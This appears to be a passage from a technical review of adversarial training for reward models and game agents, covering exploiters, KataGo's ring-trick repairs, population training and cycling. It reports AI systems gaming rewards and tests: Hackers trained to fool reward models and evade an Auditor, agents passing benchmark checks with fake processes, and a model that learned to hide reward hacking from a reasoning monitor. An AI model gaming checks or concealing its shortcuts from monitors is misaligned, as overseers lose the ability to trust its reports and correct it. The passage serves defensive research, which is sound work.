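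The Auditor seems to help because the reward model's activations contain information missing from the final score. In a test with 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model gave the two groups average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor separated them most, with 0.89 and 0.21. Beigi and colleagues offer a different explanation, that retraining is a one-time fix while the Auditor keeps checking throughout training. This is incomplete, because both the Auditor and the retrained reward model are frozen in the second stage.

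The Auditor could catch some errors that every available reward model shares, because it doesn't rely on disagreement between them. But it takes its good examples from people's judgments, so it can have the same biases they do. Beigi and colleagues list flaws in the preference data among the failures that ARA may not catch.

The experiment also does not show that a Hacker can uncover reward hacking systematically, because Beigi and colleagues chose three hacks that researchers already knew about and could measure. A fourth kind of hack could have become more common in all of these runs without appearing in the results.

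### Hacking transfers better than detection

Training a Hacker only to game coding tests also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Similarly, training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Auditors transferred less well, so a developer can't count on an Auditor trained on one kind of hack to catch the others. A detector's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Auditors had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on the kind of hack they were trained on. They scored 0.75 to 0.77 when transferred between sycophancy and length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when transferred to or from code gaming. An ARA system trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%.

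Training a Hacker on one narrow flaw may make it behave worse in general, in ways that the matching Auditor is poor at detecting. The Hacker also receives reward directly for avoiding detection. Beigi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that learned to exploit rewards later behaved well only when monitored.

The hazard is easy to exaggerate, since the Hackers here are small models and sycophancy is much less serious than sabotage. Plain training on the flawed reward model also produced a very sycophantic language model, which is the one a developer would have released. Still, some precautions seem easy enough to be worth taking: keeping the exploiter's weights separate from the main model's, restricting access to them, and labeling the exploiter's answers so that nobody later mistakes them for good training data. The hazard is also a reason against using one set of weights for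 both roles, as Self-RedTeam does, at least when the exploiter is learning to cheat.

### Exploiters for reasoning steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They help a language model find its mistakes in mathematics, but they need examples of wrong steps, which are expensive to label by hand. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train an exploiter to write these examples.

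APRM gives the exploiter a correct step and asks it to introduce an error. The exploiter earns 1 if the step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a mistake. An automatic check compares the altered step with a reference solution to decide whether the step is wrong. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps and the other half are errors from current and past versions of the exploiter, which helps prevent forgetting.

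Juneja and colleagues report that language models guided by APRM solved 3.4 percentage points more problems than those guided by the best earlier process reward model, and 5.3 points more on problems unlike the training data. Averaging the scores they list for five benchmarks and four language models gives a smaller overall gain of about 2.3 points. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with APRM as the reward solved 86.8% of problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 83.0% for the earlier process reward model and 80.0% for a reward based only on final answers.

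The exploiter's mistakes became more subtle during training. At first it miscounted the odd faces of a die, and later it took a simple average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one. But it rarely learned to misuse a theorem, and the reward model had trouble catching that kind of error. In one case, the reward model accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series that doesn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the exploiter was too small to write such errors. The reward model seems to have stayed weak at catching them because its only exploiter rarely produced them.

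### A critic that has to prove its case

In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the exploiter is a critic that takes over part of the reward model's job. *RLAC* treats a long answer as correct only if it passes every relevant check, so one failed check is enough to reject it. The critic reads an answer and names the check the answer is most likely to fail, such as a doubtful date in a biography or an input that might crash a program. An outside validator runs only that check. If the answer fails, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0, and if it passes, the payoffs reverse.

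On eight-sentence biographies, training with the critic needed about 77,000 checks, compared with about 439,000 for a method that checks every claim. It also produced more accurate biographies, with 88.9% of claims correct, compared with 86.7% for checking every claim and 72.3% for a reward model. In programming, the critic's method trained on 2,000 problems, while the other methods had about 22,000 to draw on, and it still had the highest average score on a set of benchmarks (56.6, against 55.9 for running a fixed set of tests and 55.3 for a reward model).

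Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether it needed to learn. The share of its proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the learning critic's stayed above 39%. On biographies, the writer paired with the frozen critic got a slightly higher share of claims correct (82.5% against 81.7%) by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 for those written against the learning critic.

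The validator matters even more than the critic. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct claims fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. The method is therefore best suited to claims and programs that can be checked reliably. It offers less for tasks like advice or fiction, where developers rely on reward models because no such check exists.

### How far this is from a league

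All four systems train one exploiter at a time. ARA and APRM take a small step towards a league by keeping some old exploits, but these come from successive versions of a single exploiter. None of the four trains a population of specialised exploiters against a learned reward model, and no other published system appears to do so. Juneja and colleagues suggest this as future work, with each adversary targeting a different kind of error.

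The closest work to using exploiter populations against reward models uses fixed attack methods. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models against misspellings and swapped words, token changes chosen with access to the model's weights, inserted sentences from unrelated texts, and small shifts in the model's internal representation of words. Training against one of these attacks often gave little protection against the others. Training against a combination worked better, and language models trained on the resulting reward model hacked it less. This is encouraging for specialised exploiters, although these attacks don't learn and can't discover a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of.

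Work on hand-written tests has gone a little further. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) use one model to cheat on a task, a second to patch the test and a third to confirm that an honest solution still passes. They found that many tasks have several independent flaws, so fixing one leaves the others open. In one task, an agent had to set up a virtual display but could pass by installing empty packages, running a fake process or replacing the program that reports the screen's size.

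The loop still uses a single hacker, but the hacker can read the test's source code, and patches for one task can spread to others. On KernelBench, where all tasks share one test program, the success rate of previously published exploits fell from 62% to zero. On Terminal Bench, where the tests differ more, it fell only from 50% to 39%. A single hacker seems to be much more effective when many tasks share one test than when each task has its own.

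True populations exist in neighbouring fields. *FORK* (2026), which trains guardrails for AI agents, keeps every past attacker and guardrail and uses a PSRO-style table to decide which ones to train against. *Peer Pressure* (2026) trains several attackers that plant security flaws in code and several defenders that look for them. Each member is an add-on with about 0.1% as many parameters as the language model they all share, so a population needn't use much more memory than a single exploiter.

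Someone could build the same kind of exploiter league for reward models. Huang and colleagues gave each StarCraft exploiter a particular strategy to try, and each reward-model exploiter could similarly be assigned a type of known reward hack. *HARVE* (2026) includes a benchmark with 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers in 13 categories, including false authority, missing steps in an argument and answers to a slightly different question. A reasonable first league would have one exploiter per category, plus a few with no assignment. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it is unclear whether the league would find much that a single well-trained exploiter misses.

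### Does the reward model need to be robust?

One objection to this work is that only the language model has to behave well, because developers don't release the reward model. Any reward model will fail under enough optimization pressure, but developers can limit that pressure. They can train for a while, collect people's judgments of the new answers, update the reward model and continue. On this view, a reward model reduces the number of human labels developers need, and a fragile one only means they need more. The failures should also be harmless and easy to notice. A chatbot that leaves out punctuation, for example, is a worse product, so the company has good reason to fix it.

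Adv-RM's results give the objection some support. The retrained reward model allowed much longer training, but the best language model from that training was only slightly better than the best one trained with the ordinary reward model. A developer who knew when to stop training could have had most of the benefit with the ordinary reward model.

But it is hard to know when to stop, because that takes a trustworthy measure of quality, and developers use reward models because they don't have enough of that. The problem is likely to grow as they train models to do things that people can't, since this may take far more training steps than people can keep up with, and hacking could start between batches of labels. Once training has rewarded a bad habit in the language model, later corrections may remove it or may only teach the model to hide it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),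 a survey, warns that a reward model and a language model trained together could settle into a form of hacking that is harder to see.

The quality of the reward signal affects the result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judge models used to provide the reward. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. With the weaker judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With the stronger judge, the reward and the panel's scores rose together. The stronger judge was still imperfect, so a reward model can evidently be good enough without being robust to everything.

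In practice, the reward model has to be robust to the language models that will train on it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) makes this the formal goal, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) narrows it by training a reward model only against policies that generate several answers and pick the highest-scoring one. This goal gives some guidance on which exploiters to train. ARA's Hacker starts from the same model as the language model that will later train on the reward and is penalized for drifting away from it, so it searches roughly the same answers that ordinary training will explore. The gibberish attack finds text that ordinary training will almost certainly never reach. If the reward model is only used to train a language model, most of the computing budget should go to exploiters like the Hacker. If the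 developer also uses the reward model to screen answers after release, people can attack it on purpose, and unreadable text becomes a realistic threat.

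## Repairing the weaknesses and testing the repair

After an exploiter finds a weakness, the developer has to repair the target and check that the repair worked. Checking is harder, because a target can learn to stop every attack it has seen and still fail against a new one.

### The procedure

A repair usually goes like this:

1. Have the referee confirm that the exploits are real, and set some of the exploiters aside for testing.
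2. Keep a frozen copy of the original target.
3. Train the target on the remaining exploits, mixed with plenty of ordinary data.
4. Compare the repaired target's general ability with that of the frozen copy.
5. Test the repaired target against the exploiters it trained on, the exploiters set aside earlier, and new exploiters that train against the repaired version.
6. If any of them still wins, add its exploits to the training data and repeat.

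The ordinary data keeps the target from losing its general ability. Gleave and colleagues retrained one of their simulated robots against a finished exploiter. Czempin and Gleave recount that the robot learned to beat that exploiter but did worse against its normal opponent, and that a newly trained exploiter could still beat it. It is even easier for a language model to pass a safety test by becoming less useful, because it can refuse more requests.

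The share of training games played against an exploiter can overstate how much of the training data those games supply. When Tseng and colleagues repaired KataGo, it played 18% of its training games against the exploiter and 82% against itself. KataGo learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own when it plays an exploiter, so self-play supplied (2 × 0.82) / (2 × 0.82 + 0.18), or about 90%, of the data used to train its choice of moves.

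The exploiters in the training data are the weakest test of a repair. The target trained until it could beat them, so a good result shows only that the training worked on its own examples. Held-out exploiters are a better test because they show whether the target learned anything more general, as GPT-5.6 partly did. But they were trained against the target before its repair, so they may miss a slightly different weakness in the repaired version.

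A new exploiter searches the model that the developer plans to release, as a real attacker would. It can adjust an old trick until it works again or find a weakness that the repair introduced. Only this test therefore measures how the repaired target does against an opponent that adapts to it, though the result is still only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

Tseng and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind, on the ring trick that beats KataGo. They chose Go because it looked like an easy case for defense. KataGo is far stronger than any human, its opponents can only make legal moves, and defending well doesn't conflict with playing well. Even an amateur can stop the ring trick almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

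They wanted KataGo to make no game-losing mistakes that a person would easily avoid, and to require a lot of compute to exploit. They measure how hard a target is to exploit by the least compute needed to train an exploiter that wins a given share of games without using more compute per move than the target. The compute used to train a successful exploiter is an upper limit on that minimum, since someone may find a way to train one with less.

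KataGo's developer had already begun the first repair in December 2022, starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring trick. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the trick. The original exploiter's win rate fell to zero, but after further training against the repaired KataGo, the exploiter won 92% of games with only a slightly different strategy.

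Tseng and colleagues put that extra training at 8% of the compute used for the defence. The defence figure appears to include all of KataGo's training since December 2022, nearly all of which was ordinary self-play, so the repair itself used much less compute than the comparison suggests. The 92% win rate presumably comes from games with limited search, since the best exploiter against the latest repaired version won 75% at 4,096 visits.

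The developer and the attackers went through several rounds:

- In May 2023, after five months of the repair, a retrained ring exploiter won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.
- Against the December 2023 version, another ring exploiter won 65% at the same level of search. A separate exploiter found the trick that makes KataGo give away two stones.
- In February 2024, the developer added positions from both of these exploiters to KataGo's training. By May, the ring exploiter's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the two-stone exploiter's had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits.
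- Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring exploiter against the May version. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The last exploiter started from the one that had attacked the May 2023 version and needed only 293 more GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train KataGo. The exploiter was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it because games with so much search required a lot of compute.

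The exploiters' wins also needed checking. At one point, the exploiter that later learned the two-stone trick was dragging many of its games out to the training limit of 900 moves. The training program then scored the board as it stood, so an exploiter could win by stalling in a position it would lose if play continued. Counting these games as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%. Such games disappeared only when Tseng and colleagues penalized them more heavily than the worst possible ordinary loss.

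### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter until its win rate levelled off, then trained the exploiter against the new KataGo. KataGo's training data was large enough to include the games from every earlier round.

The repair worked well on the easiest test, which was playing the exploiters KataGo had trained against. With a moderate amount of search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of these games. It had also learned each round's defence quickly. In the first round, its results stopped improving after 14 days of processor time, although training continued to 61 days in the hope of a perfect score. KataGo rarely reached a 100% win rate, which is odd given how badly the exploiters play.

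Tseng and colleagues then tested the final KataGo against three new exploiters. One continued from the previous round's exploiter and won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Another started from an early stage of exploiter training, before the ring trick had appeared, and had no access to earlier rounds' versions of KataGo. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% as much compute as the repaired KataGo. The third started from the original ring exploiter and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

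All three used a version of the ring trick. The versions differ in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it, but these differences hardly matter to a person, because the same defence works against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned many separate examples of the trick without learning what they have in common.

The repair also made KataGo a weaker player. When both used 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of its games against the version from before the nine rounds. Early experiments had suggested that a data mix with 90% self-play would preserve its strength, which is a reason to measure general ability at the end of a repair as well as in a pilot. The exploiter games may not be the only cause, because Tseng and colleagues also simplified KataGo's usual self-play by training under one set of rules and turning off several features, such as handicap games.

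### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. If so, a transformer might not have the weakness, because it can compare distant parts of the board directly.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer network from scratch. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it misjudged ring positions, even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

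This transformer program is the clearest example of why testing against held-out exploiters isn't enough. It had never trained against the original ring exploiter, which won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After the exploiter trained further against the transformer, it won 78%, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that the new design had nearly solved the problem.

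The experiment rules out convolution as the sole cause, but it doesn't prove that every transformer has the weakness. The one Tseng and colleagues tested was small and had trained for only 563 days of processor time. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an agent that only plays copies of itself may never meet a ring that it has to judge correctly, but they can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

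KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks are significantly stronger and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published an attack on them, so it is unclear whether the ring trick still works.

### What the repairs achieved

The table gives the new exploiters' results. The last column is the compute used to train each exploiter, including any earlier exploiter it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the target.

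| Target | Exploiter's trick | Exploiter's win rate | Share of target's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, continued from the last round | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
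| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from an early starting point | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

None of the repairs stopped every new exploiter, but they made attacks harder. The original KataGo lost most games to the ring exploiter even with 10 million visits. After nine rounds of repair, the win rate of the exploiter from the early starting point fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo's search increased from 512 to 4,096 visits, and more training had stopped helping. The exploiter that won 91% of games at 512 visits also failed against deeper search. An operator can therefore protect against some attacks by using more search.

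The fourth row shows why one new exploiter isn't enough for the retest. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only the exploiter in the fifth row, they might have concluded that 4,096 visits made the repaired KataGo nearly safe. But the exploiter in the fourth row won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Extra search also helped the repaired programs less against the strongest exploiters than against fixed copies of themselves.

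Most of the compute behind the transformer's 467% figure went into training the original ring exploiter against KataGo. Adapting that exploiter to the transformer took less compute than training the transformer.

Defending against any fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it could train on enough different attacks, so faster ways of finding attacks would help the defender too. That is plausible, but the nine rounds are weak evidence of how many attacks would be enough, because every round produced another version of the same trick.

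### Does a population make a better repair?

Tseng and colleagues used one line of exploiters, each continuing from the last. A population of exploiters with different starting points might have found more versions of the ring trick, or other tricks, before KataGo's training ended.

Czempin and Gleave tested this idea in two small games. They trained a main agent against a population of opponents that shared a network design and goal and differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents trained against a frozen main agent, then the main agent trained against the frozen opponents, and so on. Every agent trained for 25 million steps. They then tested the main agent the right way, by freezing it and training new exploiters against it.

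In laser tag, agents trained with populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. New exploiters overtook self-play agents in under 15 million steps, but needed almost twice as many to overtake an agent trained with 80 opponents. The results were noisy, but larger populations generally did better, with smaller gains as the population grew.

That protection took about 2 billion training steps, 25 million for each of the 80 opponents and the main agent, while an attacker still needed fewer than 30 million. Exploiters that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, but longer training made exploiters worse against self-play agents. By the end of the experiment, self-play therefore looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an exploiter against a self-play agent may be less stable, in which case the result would reflect a flaw in the attack rather than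 a strength of self-play.

In the other game, the pushing game with meaningless signals, training against two opponents made the main agent much harder to exploit than self-play did, and using 4, 8 or 16 opponents had no clear further benefit. A new exploiter had to train for at least as many steps as the main agent had before it outperformed the agent's usual opponents, and its advantage was small even after twice as many.

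Czempin and Gleave think that the number of opponents needed may depend more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on the size of its state space. The pushing game allows only a handful. If they are right, a complicated system with few real weaknesses might need only a few opponents, but nobody knows how many distinct ways there are to attack a language model.

They also argue that using this much compute can be worthwhile, because a developer often has more than an attacker and can limit how often outsiders query the model. This makes sense for a company defending a chatbot against its users, but it doesn't help with reward hacking, where the language model in training queries the reward model as often as the developer's own training run requires.

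### League training in a fairness game

In *Learning to Contest*, league-trained agents were about a third less exploitable than agents from what the paper calls "vanilla co-training". The vanilla agents trained against a fixed script, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the league and isn't evidence for populations.

In the game, six agents decide at each of 100 steps whether to claim a resource or leave it. An agent that claims it alone gets all of it. If several claim it, they lose some of it to the dispute and split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to whoever has the least. The exploitability score is a selfish agent's share of the total divided by its fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means it took everything. The table shows how the agents did when disputes wasted different amounts of the resource.

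| Share lost in a dispute | Trained on a fixed script, new exploiter | League-trained, new exploiter | League-trained, opponent that always claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 70% | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

A separate experiment compared the league, a single learning exploiter and a population of four at the two lowest levels of waste, 30% and 50%. All three methods averaged about 1.48 at 30%, and at 50% they scored between 1.18 and 1.46, with overlapping margins of error. So the study gives good evidence for training against an exploiter that learns, but little evidence that a population adds anything. With five seeds per method, though, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

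The last column of the table shows that a trained exploiter can miss a stronger attack during the retest. When disputes wasted 90%, the newly trained exploiter would have earned far more by claiming the resource at every step than with the strategy it found. The league-trained agents punished its early claims, so it learned to wait until the last quarter of the game. An untrained opponent that ignored the punishment did much better. A retest should therefore include simple scripted attacks as well as trained exploiters.

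Neither study settles whether a population would make a large system robust, because both use small networks in games with few possible actions and a score that is easy to calculate. Training 80 attackers the size of a leading language model would be impractical, and it isn't clear that attackers trained with less compute would find the same weaknesses. Czempin and Gleave also didn't compare their populations with an alternative that used the same amount of compute, such as several rounds of attack from different starting points. Their results justify trying a population on a large model, but they can't be used to predict how many exploiters it would need.

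### When a repair hides the weakness

A retest in Go shows who won, but reward hacking is harder to detect, so developers often use a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A model may write, for example, that it will change the tests because the program is too hard to fix. Penalising such statements to repair the problem also rewards the model for taking the same shortcut without mentioning it.

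*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened at Google by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (all figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026).

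A monitor that only counted suspicious statements would have shown a large improvement. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how often the model hacked, for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reward no longer depended on the visible reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since a model may find more shortcuts as training continues even without the penalty. The run was also small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

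Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The reasoning can then still serve as evidence of whether a repair to the model's behavior has worked. The same precaution applies to any detector that a developer uses during a repair. If the detector's verdicts affect the reward, the target may learn to avoid detection, and new exploiters won't reveal the problem if the same detector judges them. The retest needs a judge that wasn't used in training, such as people who inspect a sample of the solutions the detector passed.

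## Cycling and forgetting

Even if a repair passes a fair retest, further training can make the target vulnerable again to an attack it had learned to stop. This can happen because the target and its exploiters cycle through the same strategies as they respond to each other, or because the target forgets its earlier defense. The two problems look alike on a training chart but need different remedies.

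### Going round in circles

Patching against the latest attack brought the developer in the invented example back to D1. The table below follows both sides of that cycle. They take turns, starting from E1 and D1, and each trains only against the other's latest strategy:

| Turn | Who trains | Change | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker | E1 to E2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
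| 2 | Defender | D1 to D2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Attacker | E2 to E3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Defender | D2 to D3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Attacker | E3 to E1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | Defender | D3 to D1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Turn 7 repeats turn 1, so attack success swings between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

Both training curves look good because each side improves a lot every time it trains. A developer who recorded results only after the defender's turns would see a flat line at 0.1 and might think the problem was solved.

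This cycle comes from the game itself. No defence in the table stops all three exploits, so a better memory wouldn't help the defender. Forgetting is a limitation of the learner, and it can happen even when one defence works against every exploit. Suppose a fourth defence, D4, held every exploit to 0.2. A network that learned D4 and then trained only against E3 might gradually lose its protection against E1, because nothing in its training rewards keeping that protection.

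Bighashdel and colleagues trace cycling and forgetting to earlier research on co-evolution, in which populations of programs evolve against one another. Those populations went in cycles and lost traits that were useless for a while but later became useful again.

### Testing every checkpoint against every other

To tell the two apart, a developer can save a copy of each side after every round and play all the saved attackers against all the saved defenders. This cross-play matrix covers the cycle above, with a round consisting of one turn each:

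| | Defender 1 (D2) | Defender 2 (D3) | Defender 3 (D1) | Defender 4 (D2) | Defender 5 (D3) | Defender 6 (D1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 (E2) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Attacker 2 (E3) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Attacker 3 (E1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An ordinary training chart shows only the diagonal, where each attacker faces the defender from its own round and every entry is 0.1. The other entries reveal the cycle, because each row repeats every three rounds. Every defender lets through half of the attacks on average, so the sixth defender is no better than the first.

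If progress were steady, each row would instead fall from left to right and stay low, and each column would rise from top to bottom as the attackers improved. GPT-Red's checkpoints mostly followed this pattern on the attacking side.

With forgetting, the values in a row fall and then gradually rise again without a regular cycle, for example from 0.9 to 0.1, then to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The defender still does well against recent attackers, so the bad results are concentrated in the corner where the oldest attackers meet the newest defenders.

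The matrix doesn't always distinguish cycling from forgetting. A short run may cover only part of a slow cycle, and forgetting also produces a loop if the attacker keeps rediscovering tricks that the defender has forgotten. A more direct test is to train a copy of the latest defender on all the saved attacks together. If the copy stops them all, a single defence was possible and the original had forgotten it. If fixing one weakness in the copy always opens another, the game is probably cyclic, at least for models of that size.

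The workload shouldn't be much of an obstacle. With twenty checkpoints per side and 200 prompts per pairing, there are 400 pairings and 80,000 answers to judge. Using every fourth checkpoint reduces that to 5,000 answers, but could miss a cycle shorter than the gap between checkpoints.

### How much of a game is cyclic

Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every agent's results average to zero, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. A table of results can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. If each agent's rating is its average result, the transitive part of a match result is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

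Their theorem covers symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same strategies. Attackers and defenders have different strategies, but one way to make their game symmetric is to pair an attacker with a defender as a team. A team's score in a match is its attack success rate minus the other team's. In the invented table, E2 and D2 beat E1 and D1 by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. E3 and D3 beat E2 and D2 by the same margin, as do E1 and D1 against E3 and D3. Each team has an average score of zero, so the game is purely cyclic.

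A game can have a cyclic part without containing any real cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 0.3. Their ratings are 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so in the transitive part A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2 and A beats C by 0.4. Subtracting this from the actual results leaves A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, each by 0.1. The remainder is a rock-paper-scissors cycle, even though A beats both opponents in the actual game. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are often like this, transitive but not additive. It splits a table into simpler games that are each either fully transitive or fully cyclic. A developer can also count the trios in which the first member beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar.

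*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that in many real games, cycling is most common among strategies of middling strength. There are few ways to play almost perfectly and few distinct ways to lose to everyone, but many mediocre styles that beat one another in cycles. If strategies are arranged vertically by strength, and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength, the shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top.

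*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* tested this on about 1,000 agents per game by repeatedly finding the equilibrium, setting aside the strategies it used and solving the game again with the rest. Each set of removed strategies forms a layer that represents a level of strength, and layers with more strategies are wider parts of the spinning top. This shape is a reason to train against a population, because an agent that has to beat every style at its own level can't succeed by switching between styles that beat one another and has to get stronger. The population therefore needs to be large enough to cover the widest layer that training passes through.

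*JiangJun* (2023) offers some independent support for the spinning-top shape. It analysed more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most cycling at middling skill. But some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, clearly don't have this shape. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that the AlphaStar league, which Czarnecki and colleagues had counted as a spinning top, behaves differently from board games such as Hex. In the league, the number of cyclic relations is strongly correlated with strength.

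### Is language-model red teaming a spinning top?

Ma and colleagues say that the game in GRTS has a spinning-top structure because the variance of its payoffs rose and then fell during training. But a game with no cycles can produce the same curve. If a defender steadily improves and attack success falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.1, the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), goes from 0.16 to 0.25 to 0.09. GRTS's payoffs are toxicity scores, which don't follow that formula exactly, but their variance should also be large when the answers are split between harmful and safe. A spinning-top structure involves cycles among strategies of similar strength, which variance over time doesn't measure.

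Ma and colleagues' own cross-play results suggest steady progress rather than cycling. When they played attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other, attack success generally rose with later attackers and fell with later defenders. Cycles could still exist among the models within a round, and a better test would sort the models into layers and count the cycles in each. For now, the case for using populations in red teaming rests less on evidence of cycling than on direct comparisons, such as GRTS's finding that models trained against a single opponent performed poorly against population-trained ones.

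### Learning from the average opponent

In the six-turn cycle, the defender uses D1, D2 and D3 equally often, so its checkpoints together form the equilibrium mixture, although no single checkpoint is close to it. Fictitious play uses this by having each player respond to all the opponent's past actions, not just the latest one. George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951, according to *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026).

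Julia Robinson proved the same year that this works in two-player zero-sum games, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts. The players may keep switching strategies, but their average play approaches an equilibrium. It can fail when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave an example with three strategies per player in which play cycles through the same combinations of strategies, staying longer at each one, so the averages never settle. This matters for red teaming because extra rewards often break the zero-sum condition. Ma and colleagues' convergence proof for GRTS, for example, requires the weight on the diversity bonus to shrink to zero.

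Convergence can also be extremely slow. According to *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), the classical analysis guarantees that after t steps of a game with m and n strategies, the error is at most proportional to

t^(−1/(m + n − 2))

With ten strategies each, the guaranteed rate is t^(−1/18), so guaranteeing half the error takes about 260,000 times as many steps. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of t^(−1/2), which would take only four times as many. The 2025 paper disproves this with a ten-by-ten game in which the error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first step. The 2026 paper shows that the exponent can be as close to zero as one likes. In a population of language models, every step means training a new best response, so no developer could rely on guarantees like these.

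### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over past opponents | Storing and replaying old opponents | Average play converges in two-player zero-sum games, perhaps very slowly |
| Replay pool of old attacks | Part of each training batch | None |
| Slowly updated opponents | An extra copy of each model | None in general |
| Equilibrium mixture, as in PSRO | A table of results and several models to deploy | The best worst case among known strategies, and an equilibrium of the full game if the best responses are exact |
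| Regularised learning | Repeated training towards a moving reference | In theory, one policy converges in two-player zero-sum games |

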